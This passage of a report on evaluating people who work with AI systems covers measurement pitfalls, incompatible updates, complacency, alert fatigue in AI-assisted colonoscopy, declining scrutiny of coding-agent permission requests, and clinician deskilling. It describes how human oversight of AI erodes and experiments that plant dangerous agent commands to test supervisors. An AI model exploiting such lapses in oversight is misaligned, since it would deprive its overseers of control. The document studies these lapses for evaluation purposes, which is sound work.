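Kopanitsa also notes that using an AI can affect the outcomes that people later use to judge it, although the study did not measure this. Suppose an AI warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Nurses treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. In the records, 20% of the warnings then appear correct instead of 40%, although the AI and the nurses both performed well. If the developer retrains the AI on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop warning about them.

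The data can also make an AI look better than it is. Many organisations treat the reviewer's final decision as the right answer. If an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and reviewers correct 60 of its 100 errors, the final decisions match the AI's output on 940 cases, so the AI appears to be 94% accurate. If reviewers become complacent and correct only 20 errors, its apparent accuracy rises to 98%.

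To avoid this, the evaluator needs answers that don't depend on the AI's output, such as the judgments of experts who have not seen it. Test results such as biopsies are also useful, but doctors may order fewer biopsies where the AI found nothing, so some missed cancers will never appear in the records. When people act on predictions, the records should include what they did. If it is safe, the organisation can also withhold a random sample of predictions and see what happens without them.

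### When a better AI makes the team worse

People who use an AI repeatedly learn where they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. A worker could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and break even. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

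After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers updated the AI to be right 85% of the time. Some workers got a compatible update, which made no new errors. For example, an AI that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. Others got an incompatible update, which failed on some objects that the old version had got right. Compatible updates improved the results, but workers with an incompatible update did worse than workers whose AI was never updated.

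For example, suppose a worker knows that the old AI fails on 20 of every 100 objects, pays for the answer on those 20 and accepts the AI's answer on the other 80. The worker keeps this strategy after the update.

| AI | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Old version, wrong on the 20 objects | 80 × 4 = 320 cents |
| Compatible update, wrong on 15 of the same 20 objects | 80 × 4 = 320 cents |
| Incompatible update, wrong on 15 of the other 80 objects | 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents |

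This is an extreme example because all the new errors occur where the worker trusts the AI. Once the worker learns the new pattern, they could earn 340 cents with either update. Workers in the experiment learned the result after every object, so people with slower feedback could take much longer to adjust.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

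Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 950. If the new version gets 870 of those 900 right, compatibility is 870 / 900, or about 97%. The update corrects 80 errors but introduces 30 new ones, which the rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% does not show.

When the researchers retrained simple models for three real tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, the new models were better overall but their compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. The researchers had increased the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, so ordinary updates may cause less disruption. Developers can also train the new version to avoid new errors, by adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

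total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

Training minimises this total, so a larger λ produces fewer new errors. Accuracy falls only slightly at first, but the loss grows as the developer demands more compatibility. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the training to individual users and improved this trade-off by about 20% on average, and by much more for a few users.

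Users may not notice that an update has made an AI worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an AI's moves in a simple game, then chose between its old and updated versions. When the update was harmful overall, participants who saw both versions play the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw a board on which the two versions' scores differed most. The researchers had told participants that updates could make the AI worse, so a general warning is probably not enough. Professionals may respond differently to a vendor's update because, unlike the participants, they did not help produce it.

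### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

An evaluator can check whether the AI has changed by rerunning it on a fixed set of cases with trusted answers, both at regular intervals and after every update. The set should cover the important kinds of case and store the inputs exactly as the AI receives them. The developer should not have access to the set, because training on it would raise the score without making the AI better at other cases.

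The AI should attempt each case several times. If an AI has a 90% chance of getting each of 200 cases right, its scores on two single runs can easily differ by 6 percentage points by chance. If each score averages five runs per case, the difference would usually be under 3 points.

A fixed set can't reveal drift caused by new kinds of input, because its own inputs never change. The evaluator should therefore test the AI on recent cases too, and compare the results with the combined performance of people and AI on those cases:

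| AI on fixed cases | AI on recent cases | People and AI on recent cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The AI has changed |
| Same | Worse | Worse | The cases, input data or working practices have changed |
| Same | Same | Worse | People have changed |
| Worse | Worse | Same | The AI has changed, but people are making up for it |

These explanations are only a starting point, since several things can change at once. Recent cases may also be harder than earlier ones for people but not for the AI.

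The evaluator also needs a record of which version produced each output, including settings such as reasoning effort, the model's instructions and the alert threshold. An organisation that uses an AI over the internet may get a different model without asking for one. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main comparison because requests for it were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that someone approve each update and that pathology departments have a plan for returning to the previous version. It also recommends assessing the effect of any new scanner, staining method or change in workflow, and validating the AI again if necessary.

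An update that scores higher on the fixed cases may still be unsafe for the team. The evaluator should list the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and mix some of them into a test for experienced users. Some of these users should keep the old version for comparison. The evaluator should also test people who have never used the AI. If these first-time users catch the new errors and experienced users don't, the problem is probably habit, and showing users where the two versions differ may help. If neither group catches them, the errors are probably hard for anyone to spot, and the organisation may need to keep the old version or send those cases to people without the AI's answer.

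## Following people from one shift to many months of use

If a team's results change while the AI and the cases stay the same, people are probably using the AI differently. How they check its output can change within twenty minutes, over a working day or over months, so an evaluator has to measure the same people repeatedly over each of these periods.

### What to record

The catch rate is the most informative measure, but it requires cases where the evaluator knows the AI is wrong. Evaluators can usually get the other measures from software logs with little effort, but any of these measures can change for harmless reasons.

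| Measure | Change that suggests less checking | Harmless explanation for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Falls | The AI's remaining errors are harder to spot |
| Agreement with the AI | Rises | The AI has become more accurate |
| Time per case | Falls | People have become quicker with practice |
| Overrides (outputs a person changes or rejects) | Fall | People have stopped rejecting correct outputs |
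| Interruptions (times a person stops the AI while it works) | Fall | The AI makes fewer mistakes |

For example, take an AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. At first, a reviewer overrides 120 of its outputs. Six months later, the reviewer overrides only 60, so agreement with the AI has risen from 88% to 94%. The same rise could accompany a large improvement or a decline:

| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final decisions right |
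|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 120 | 60 | 60 | 90% |
| Later, if checking improved | 60 | 55 | 5 | 95% |
| Later, if checking got worse | 60 | 20 | 40 | 88% |

The mix of decisions that reach a person can change too. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. A combined rejection rate would rise if the agent proposed more plans, even if users were no more careful. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request. If people exempt the safest commands first, the remaining requests are riskier. An equally careful user should reject more of them, so a steady approval rate could mean that users are checking less carefully.

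Within a shift, the evaluator should record when each case arrived, how many cases the person had already done, and when they took breaks. Over weeks, the number of cases a person has done with the AI is more useful than the date, because one person may use it hourly and another twice a month. Over months, the evaluator also needs the AI's version, the mix of cases, and a code for each person that links their early and late results, so that staff turnover is not mistaken for a change in behaviour.

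### Within a session

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they call the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant-reliability automation were much worse at catching its failures than people with variable-reliability automation.

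*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this kind, with 24 adults. The automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block at high reliability and 9 at low. The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 later ones. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

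Whether the constant automation was good or poor made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that people who meet unchanging automation would form a view of it early and stop questioning it. Dell'Acqua proposed a different mechanism for the recruiters, who knew how accurate their AI was and checked less when it was better. But the experiment may have been too coarse to detect an effect of reliability. At high reliability, each person had only two failures to catch per block, so their catch rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

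The 1993 experiments also found that people caught automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. A study in which radiologists sit in a quiet room and only check AI marks could therefore miss complacency that appears on a ward, where they also answer the phone and advise colleagues. The evaluator should keep these other duties in the test.

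Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands suggests a similar decline in people supervising a coding agent. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been approving everything quickly from the start. To measure a decline within each person, the evaluator would have to plant several errors per session, spaced widely enough that people do not start looking for them.

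### Over a working day

Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, looked for a decline during doctors' ordinary working days. They analysed 1,700 planned colonoscopies at the University of Montreal Hospital Center, 880 with an AI that alerts the doctor to possible growths and 820 without it. They grouped the procedures by their position in the doctor's day and compared adenoma detection rates (ADR), with 95% intervals in brackets:

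| Position in the doctor's day | ADR without AI | ADR with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third procedure | 39.4% (35.1–43.8) | 49.9% (45.5–54.3) | +10.5 points |
| Fourth to seventh procedure | 40.9% (32.9–49.5) | 39.9% (33.8–46.3) | −1.0 points |

A pooled comparison would hide this pattern. Huang and colleagues do not report how many procedures were early or late, but if two thirds were early in both groups, the pooled rates would be 46.6% with AI and 39.9% without. Early patients would gain more than 10 percentage points and late ones nothing, but a hospital that saw only the pooled rates might expect a gain of almost 7 points for every patient.

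The researchers suggest alert fatigue as an explanation: people respond less to alerts after seeing many of them. General tiredness is a weaker explanation, because it should also have lowered the rate without AI. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy followed the same pattern. AI raised it by 0.27 in early procedures (interval 0.14 to 0.41) and by 0.11 in later ones (−0.09 to 0.31).

But the conclusion that the benefit "disappeared" is stronger than the data justify. The late interval for adenomas per colonoscopy includes the whole early gain of 0.27. For ADR, a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a late difference of between about −11 and +9 points, so the AI may still have helped later in the day. By the same calculation, the AI's benefit fell by 11.5 points from early to late, with an interval from about −1 to +24, which just includes zero.

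The study is also a secondary analysis of data from one centre, published as a conference abstract. Patients were not randomly assigned to early or late slots, so the later patients may have differed. Only doctors with long lists perform a fourth procedure, and they may use the AI differently from their colleagues. The analysis adjusted for withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the instrument. If doctors with AI hurry later in the day, this adjustment could hide part of the effect on patients.

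The abstract gives no data on how doctors responded to individual alerts. Experts could test whether alert fatigue is the cause by using video recordings to find the alerts that marked a real adenoma, then comparing the share doctors dismissed early and late in the day.

Other studies of AI in colonoscopy found no such loss. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, combined two randomised trials from Wuhan, with 1,780 patients. They split each morning and afternoon into an early and a late session, and compared several kinds of AI help:

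| Help | ADR in early sessions | ADR in late sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| AI that marks growths | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| AI that monitors how the doctor withdraws the instrument | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

The rate with the AI that only marks growths, the kind used in Montreal, fell by almost 11 points, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The rate without AI fell by 8 points, so the benefit of this AI shrank from about 12 points early to 9 points late. An evaluator who followed only the doctors with AI might have blamed alert fatigue for a decline that mostly also happened without AI. The groups with the monitoring AI showed no decline, perhaps because it reminded hurried doctors to slow down.

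In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), a trial at several hospitals, AI raised the ADR by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after. Time of day is a cruder measure than the number of procedures a doctor has done that day, since a doctor may start work at noon. Still, the three studies together don't support a general rule that AI helps less as the day goes on. A hospital would have to compare its own doctors' results with and without AI, at both the start and end of their procedure lists.

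### Over weeks and months

Studies of partly automated cars have followed the same people for longer. Pilot Assist, a system in some Volvo cars, controls speed and following distance and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers drove a car with this system while instruments recorded their behaviour. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle electronic devices. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers at first showed little or no difference between manual and automated driving, but after a month with Pilot Assist they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

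A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied 29 drivers in three groups. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist were more common in weeks three and four than in the first two weeks. In the third group, levels were high throughout. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that these drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. Measuring only change over time would miss the problem in the third group, so an evaluator needs to judge the level as well as the trend.

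Both studies compared automated and manual driving by the same people, so it is unlikely that the drivers had become careless in general. But the groups were small and the trials lasted only four weeks. Drivers taking their hands off the wheel is also a sign of less attention, not a measure of missed hazards. An evaluator could measure missed hazards in a simulator by making the automation fail in week one and again in week four.

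Coding agents provide far more data, over longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier figures on experienced Claude Code users, reports that the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.

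Anthropic favours the reassuring interpretation, that experienced users watch the agent and step in when it matters instead of approving every step. This is plausible, because someone who has seen hundreds of harmless commands may know which situations deserve attention. Across all users, the most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

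The same figures could also reflect worse checking. With full automatic approval, users can't stop a command before it runs, and they may interrupt only after the agent has deleted files. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already received enough help.

Interruptions may also replace refusals. For example, a new user who receives five requests per turn and refuses 3% of them would make 15 refusals over 100 turns. If this user also interrupts 5 times, that makes 20 interventions. An experienced user who approves every request automatically but interrupts 9 times would make only 9 interventions. The interruption rate would almost double, while total interventions would fall by more than half.

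The comparison also mixes changes within users with differences between users. The automatic-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably left. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

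To decide between the two readings, an evaluator needs to know which turns contained a serious mistake and whether the user stopped it in time. In this invented example, 50 of every 1,000 turns contain one:

| Users | Turns interrupted | Mistakes stopped before harm | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Experienced, if checking is better directed | 90 | 30 | 60% |
| Experienced, if checking is worse | 90 | 5 | 10% |

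When counting mistakes for new users, the evaluator should include those the users stopped by refusing a request. The evaluator should also follow the same users as they gain experience and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

Anthropic has published some outcome data, but none that answers this question. For its August 2026 article on automatic review, it used a model to score sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. The article compared manual approval with the automatic reviewer, but it did not compare new users with experienced ones. Scoring a random sample of sessions the same way and grouping the results by the user's experience would be much more informative.

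Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares success rates across levels of user expertise. Sessions showed evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise. But expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with the agent, so a user with 750 sessions can still be a novice. A model also judged expertise partly from whether users corrected the agent, so the rating partly reflects how well the session went.

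Interviews can help explain why people approve so much. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, stopped reading the agent's output and only tested whether it ran.

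Many respondents also said they checked selectively. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Both readings of Anthropic's data could therefore be true of the same person, who might skim familiar requests but stop to check a deletion. Someone who checks this way could approve a dangerous command because it looks familiar.

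Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. A system that learns from past clicks could therefore treat a tired user's approvals as permission to stop asking. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and the researchers suspect that more than a third of the volunteers have become less careful. An evaluator could ask people how closely they read requests, then plant a few that only a careful reader would refuse.

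### How beliefs about the AI change

How closely people check depends partly on how reliable they believe the AI is. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

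The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from evidence. If a person starts with a belief *p*₀ that the AI will be right, and holds it as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier observations, then after *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones

updated belief = (*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

For instance, a person who starts at 90% with *S* = 10 should fall to 9/11, or 82%, after one wrong answer, but rise only to 10/11, or 91%, after one right answer.

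On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the rule implied (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would match the rule). This average combines the 67.3% of estimates that did not change at all after feedback with the rest, which had a slope of 0.949, close to the full adjustment. It therefore does not show that everyone adjusted a little.

If ten radiologists see the AI make a mistake and the rule implies a fall of 8 points, an average fall of 4 could mean that all ten lowered their estimates by 4, or that five lowered theirs by 8 and five did not react. In the second case, half of the radiologists trust the AI as much as before, and a hospital programme that reminds everyone to be slightly more cautious would miss the problem. The evaluator should therefore report the share of people whose estimates never move, alongside the average.

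People may learn something without changing the estimate they report. In the example above, a right answer should raise the belief by less than one point, so a person who thinks in round numbers would sensibly keep reporting 90%. Biswas and colleagues warn that they can't separate real inertia from rounding or from changes too small to report. The slope of 0.949 also covers only estimates that moved, so it leaves out any small adjustments that people did not report. Researchers can check behaviour as well. If radiologists spend longer on the next few scans after an AI error, they have probably reacted to it, even if their reported estimate stays the same.

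When an AI makes an error can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, along with an AI's classification of each image. The AI made either no errors or a single false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. People's trust at the end depended on how severe the error was and when it came, even though the timing didn't change the AI's overall accuracy. The researchers warn that a company could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well.

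The experiment measured trust only once, after a short session, so it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes how people check the AI's output. But the result is a reason to be careful with surveys in a long study. If the AI happens to fail just before the survey in month six, lower trust could reflect that one failure rather than six months of experience. Evaluators should vary when planted errors appear and record how recently each person saw the AI fail.

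### When people learn the AI's bias

Repeated use can also change how people judge a case before they see the AI's output. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people judged whether the faces in a group were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" about 65% of the time.

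New participants then judged faces with this AI. On each trial they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from about 50% before they used the AI to about 56% while they used it, and the bias grew the longer they used it. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, and participants often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

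The learning can also help. In another task, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate themselves. The experiments were short and used simple judgments with little at stake, so they do not show that a radiologist would absorb an AI's bias over a year. Professionals also have training and other sources of feedback that could correct such a bias.

If this does happen at work, it can mislead an evaluator who treats the first judgment as what the person would have thought without the AI. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases that the AI gets wrong, a reviewer's first judgment is initially right on 80, and the reviewer keeps 60 of those judgments after seeing the AI's output. Relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of right first judgments that survive wrong advice, is 60/80, or 75%. A year later, the reviewer has picked up some of the AI's bias, is right at first on only 60 cases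 and keeps 45. RSR is still 75% (45/60), so the reviewer seems to resist bad advice as well as before, but now catches only 45 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 60. The evaluator can detect this by tracking the accuracy of first judgments over time and comparing it with that of similar people who have not used the AI.

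## Testing what people can still do without the AI

People who work with an AI for months may get worse at the task itself, because the AI does part of what they used to practise. An *unassisted test* checks for this directly by having them do the task without the AI.

### Why combined performance hides skill loss

Suppose a doctor working alone finds 75% of the adenomas in a set of colonoscopies, and an AI marks 90% of them. If their misses are independent and the doctor accepts every correct mark, then

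share found together = 1 − (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*)

where *h* is the share the doctor finds alone and *m* is the share the AI marks. Over a year, the doctor's unaided share falls to 60%.

| Situation | AI marks | Found together at first | Found together a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growths | 90% | 97.5% | 96% |
| Unfamiliar growths | 50% | 87.5% | 80% |
| AI out of service | 0% | 75% | 60% |

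On ordinary growths, a 15-point loss in skill lowers the combined result by only 1.5 points, which a hospital could easily mistake for chance. That drop means the number of growths missed by both the doctor and the AI rises from 25 to 40 per 1,000. Both numbers would probably be higher in practice, because doctors and the AI tend to miss the same growths. The same loss in skill lowers the combined result by 7.5 points on growths that the AI handles badly, and by all 15 when the AI is off.

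*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Good results with an AI also poorly predict what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. Those who asked did better with the AI than they did afterwards without it. In the last phase, they got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. People chose whether to ask, so this gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

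### How to run an unassisted test

The evaluator needs a baseline from before people start using the AI, because nobody can reconstruct it later. Two or three rounds of testing are better than one, since a person who happens to do well in a single round will usually seem to decline in the next.

Later rounds need new cases, because people remember old ones, and the new cases have to be equally hard. One way to ensure this is to divide the cases into two sets at random and have half the staff start with each set. Recorded scans or videos are convenient and put no patient at risk, but they can't test every skill. For example, a doctor watching a recorded colonoscopy does not steer the instrument. People may also try harder in an announced test than on an ordinary day when the AI is down.

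Testing during real work avoids both problems, but patients may be worse off without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, about 8 fewer patients in every 100 would have an adenoma found if they were examined without the AI. Observational studies often find no benefit from the AI, in which case testing without it would do patients almost no harm.

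Testing at three, six and twelve months would detect both quick and slow changes. But each test is also practice, so frequent testing could preserve the skill it is meant to measure. The evaluator can check this by testing some people only at twelve months.

The test also needs a comparison group that never had the AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes unassisted capability as *K*₀ at the start and *K*₁ after a period of use, so the change is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. The effect of the AI is then

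effect = Δ*K* with the AI − Δ*K* without the AI

In this invented example, all the scores come from tests without the AI:

| Group | At the start | After a year | Change | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff, with AI at work | 80% | 74% | −6 | −5 |
| Experienced staff, no AI at work | 80% | 79% | −1 | |
| Trainees, with AI at work | 40% | 60% | +20 | −10 |
| Trainees, no AI at work | 40% | 70% | +30 | |

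The experienced staff lost skill. The trainees improved a great deal, which would please a manager who saw only their scores, but they would have improved more without the AI. The improvement they missed was larger than the loss the AI caused among the experienced staff.

Finally, the evaluator should leave the AI off for a run of cases and record how long people take to return to their baseline. A doctor who recovers within 20 cases had probably got out of the habit of searching carefully, and may need only a short warm-up before a planned outage. A doctor who has not recovered after several months has more likely lost the ability, and needs retraining. An average over the whole period without AI would hide this difference.

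### The fall in adenoma detection in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. In late 2021, as part of a trial, the centres installed an AI that marks suspected growths. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from roughly three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

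| Colonoscopies | Number | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, the ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), but these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

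It is much harder to say whether the AI caused the fall. Differences in the patients' age and sex explain almost none of it. Patients in the second period were more often men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer. Adjusting for sex, age group and alarm symptoms moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69 (a value below 1 means lower odds of finding an adenoma). But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients, so no analysis of these records can fully adjust for it.

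That gap matters because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in the same period, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, or been more tired by the end of the day. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. But they were no longer doing screening colonoscopies, so it isn't clear that their total workload rose.

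Season could also explain the drop, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. The study had no monthly results from earlier years (an interrupted time series) or from centres without the AI, which could show whether detection usually dips in winter.

Patient selection is less of a concern here than in most hospital data, because the date decided whether the AI was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. Assigning by date is not quite as good as assigning each patient at random, since some clinics may fall on particular days, but the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

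An earlier trial of the same AI found a relative increase of about 20% in the ADR, which would have raised 28.4% to about 34%, but the centres reached only 25.3% with the AI. A change in patients would easily explain this shortfall, because it would lower detection with or without the AI. Skill loss could also explain it, because the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view, and a less careful doctor brings less into view.

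These figures also show why the baseline has to be measured before the AI is introduced. The AI seems to add 2.9 points when compared with unaided work in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 when compared with the months before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the control group are already used to it.

The fall was also very uneven. The two centres that began with the highest rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points. By the published counts, the other two fell by only 3.8 and 0.8 points. A centre that has an unusually good autumn will tend to fall back afterwards, which could explain the unevenness. It would explain the overall fall only if the four centres combined had a lucky autumn. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the missing detections. With so few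 doctors, this may have nothing to do with sex, but the average fall of 6 points describes neither the women nor the men well.

In a reply that appears alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the researchers say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needs trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. Their caution seems right, though some people read the study as proof that AI erodes skill within three months. The fall is a strong reason to run unassisted tests, but it doesn't reliably show how much skill doctors lose.

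### What happened in Norway and Kraków

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure comes from Norway's national quality registry, and doctors can record it without waiting for a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

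| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no detectable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's performance changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to persist.

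The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting gain because it mostly reflects which doctors did the most colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and two with above-average rates did more than half of the total. If every doctor had repeated their own first-phase rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%. These doctors were also still learning, and their last-phase colonoscopies came on average about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm from the AI. The study lacked a comparison group that never had the AI, so this can't be ruled out.

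The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish result. Their odds ratio from first phase to last was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that interval, but it is also uncertain, and a rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives p = 0.07. Both could be imprecise measurements of the same small decline.

In the Kraków study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had learned with an AI from the start and three who had trained without one. They looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors had a higher ADR (35.5% compared with 30.3%) and found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

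Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking the AI's frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer inspecting it, though 38% of those times are missing.

The published interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, comes from treating 6,000 patients as the sample, but the question is about doctors, and there were only six. If doctors' long-run rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three would differ by at least as much as the observed difference about one time in five, even if the AI had no effect. The trainees also had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training, and there is no record of how good they were during training.

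| Study | Who worked without AI | When | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | On some days, while using AI on others | The same doctors before AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced and inexperienced doctors | After giving up AI | The same doctors before AI |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Newly trained doctors | After training with AI | Doctors who trained without it |

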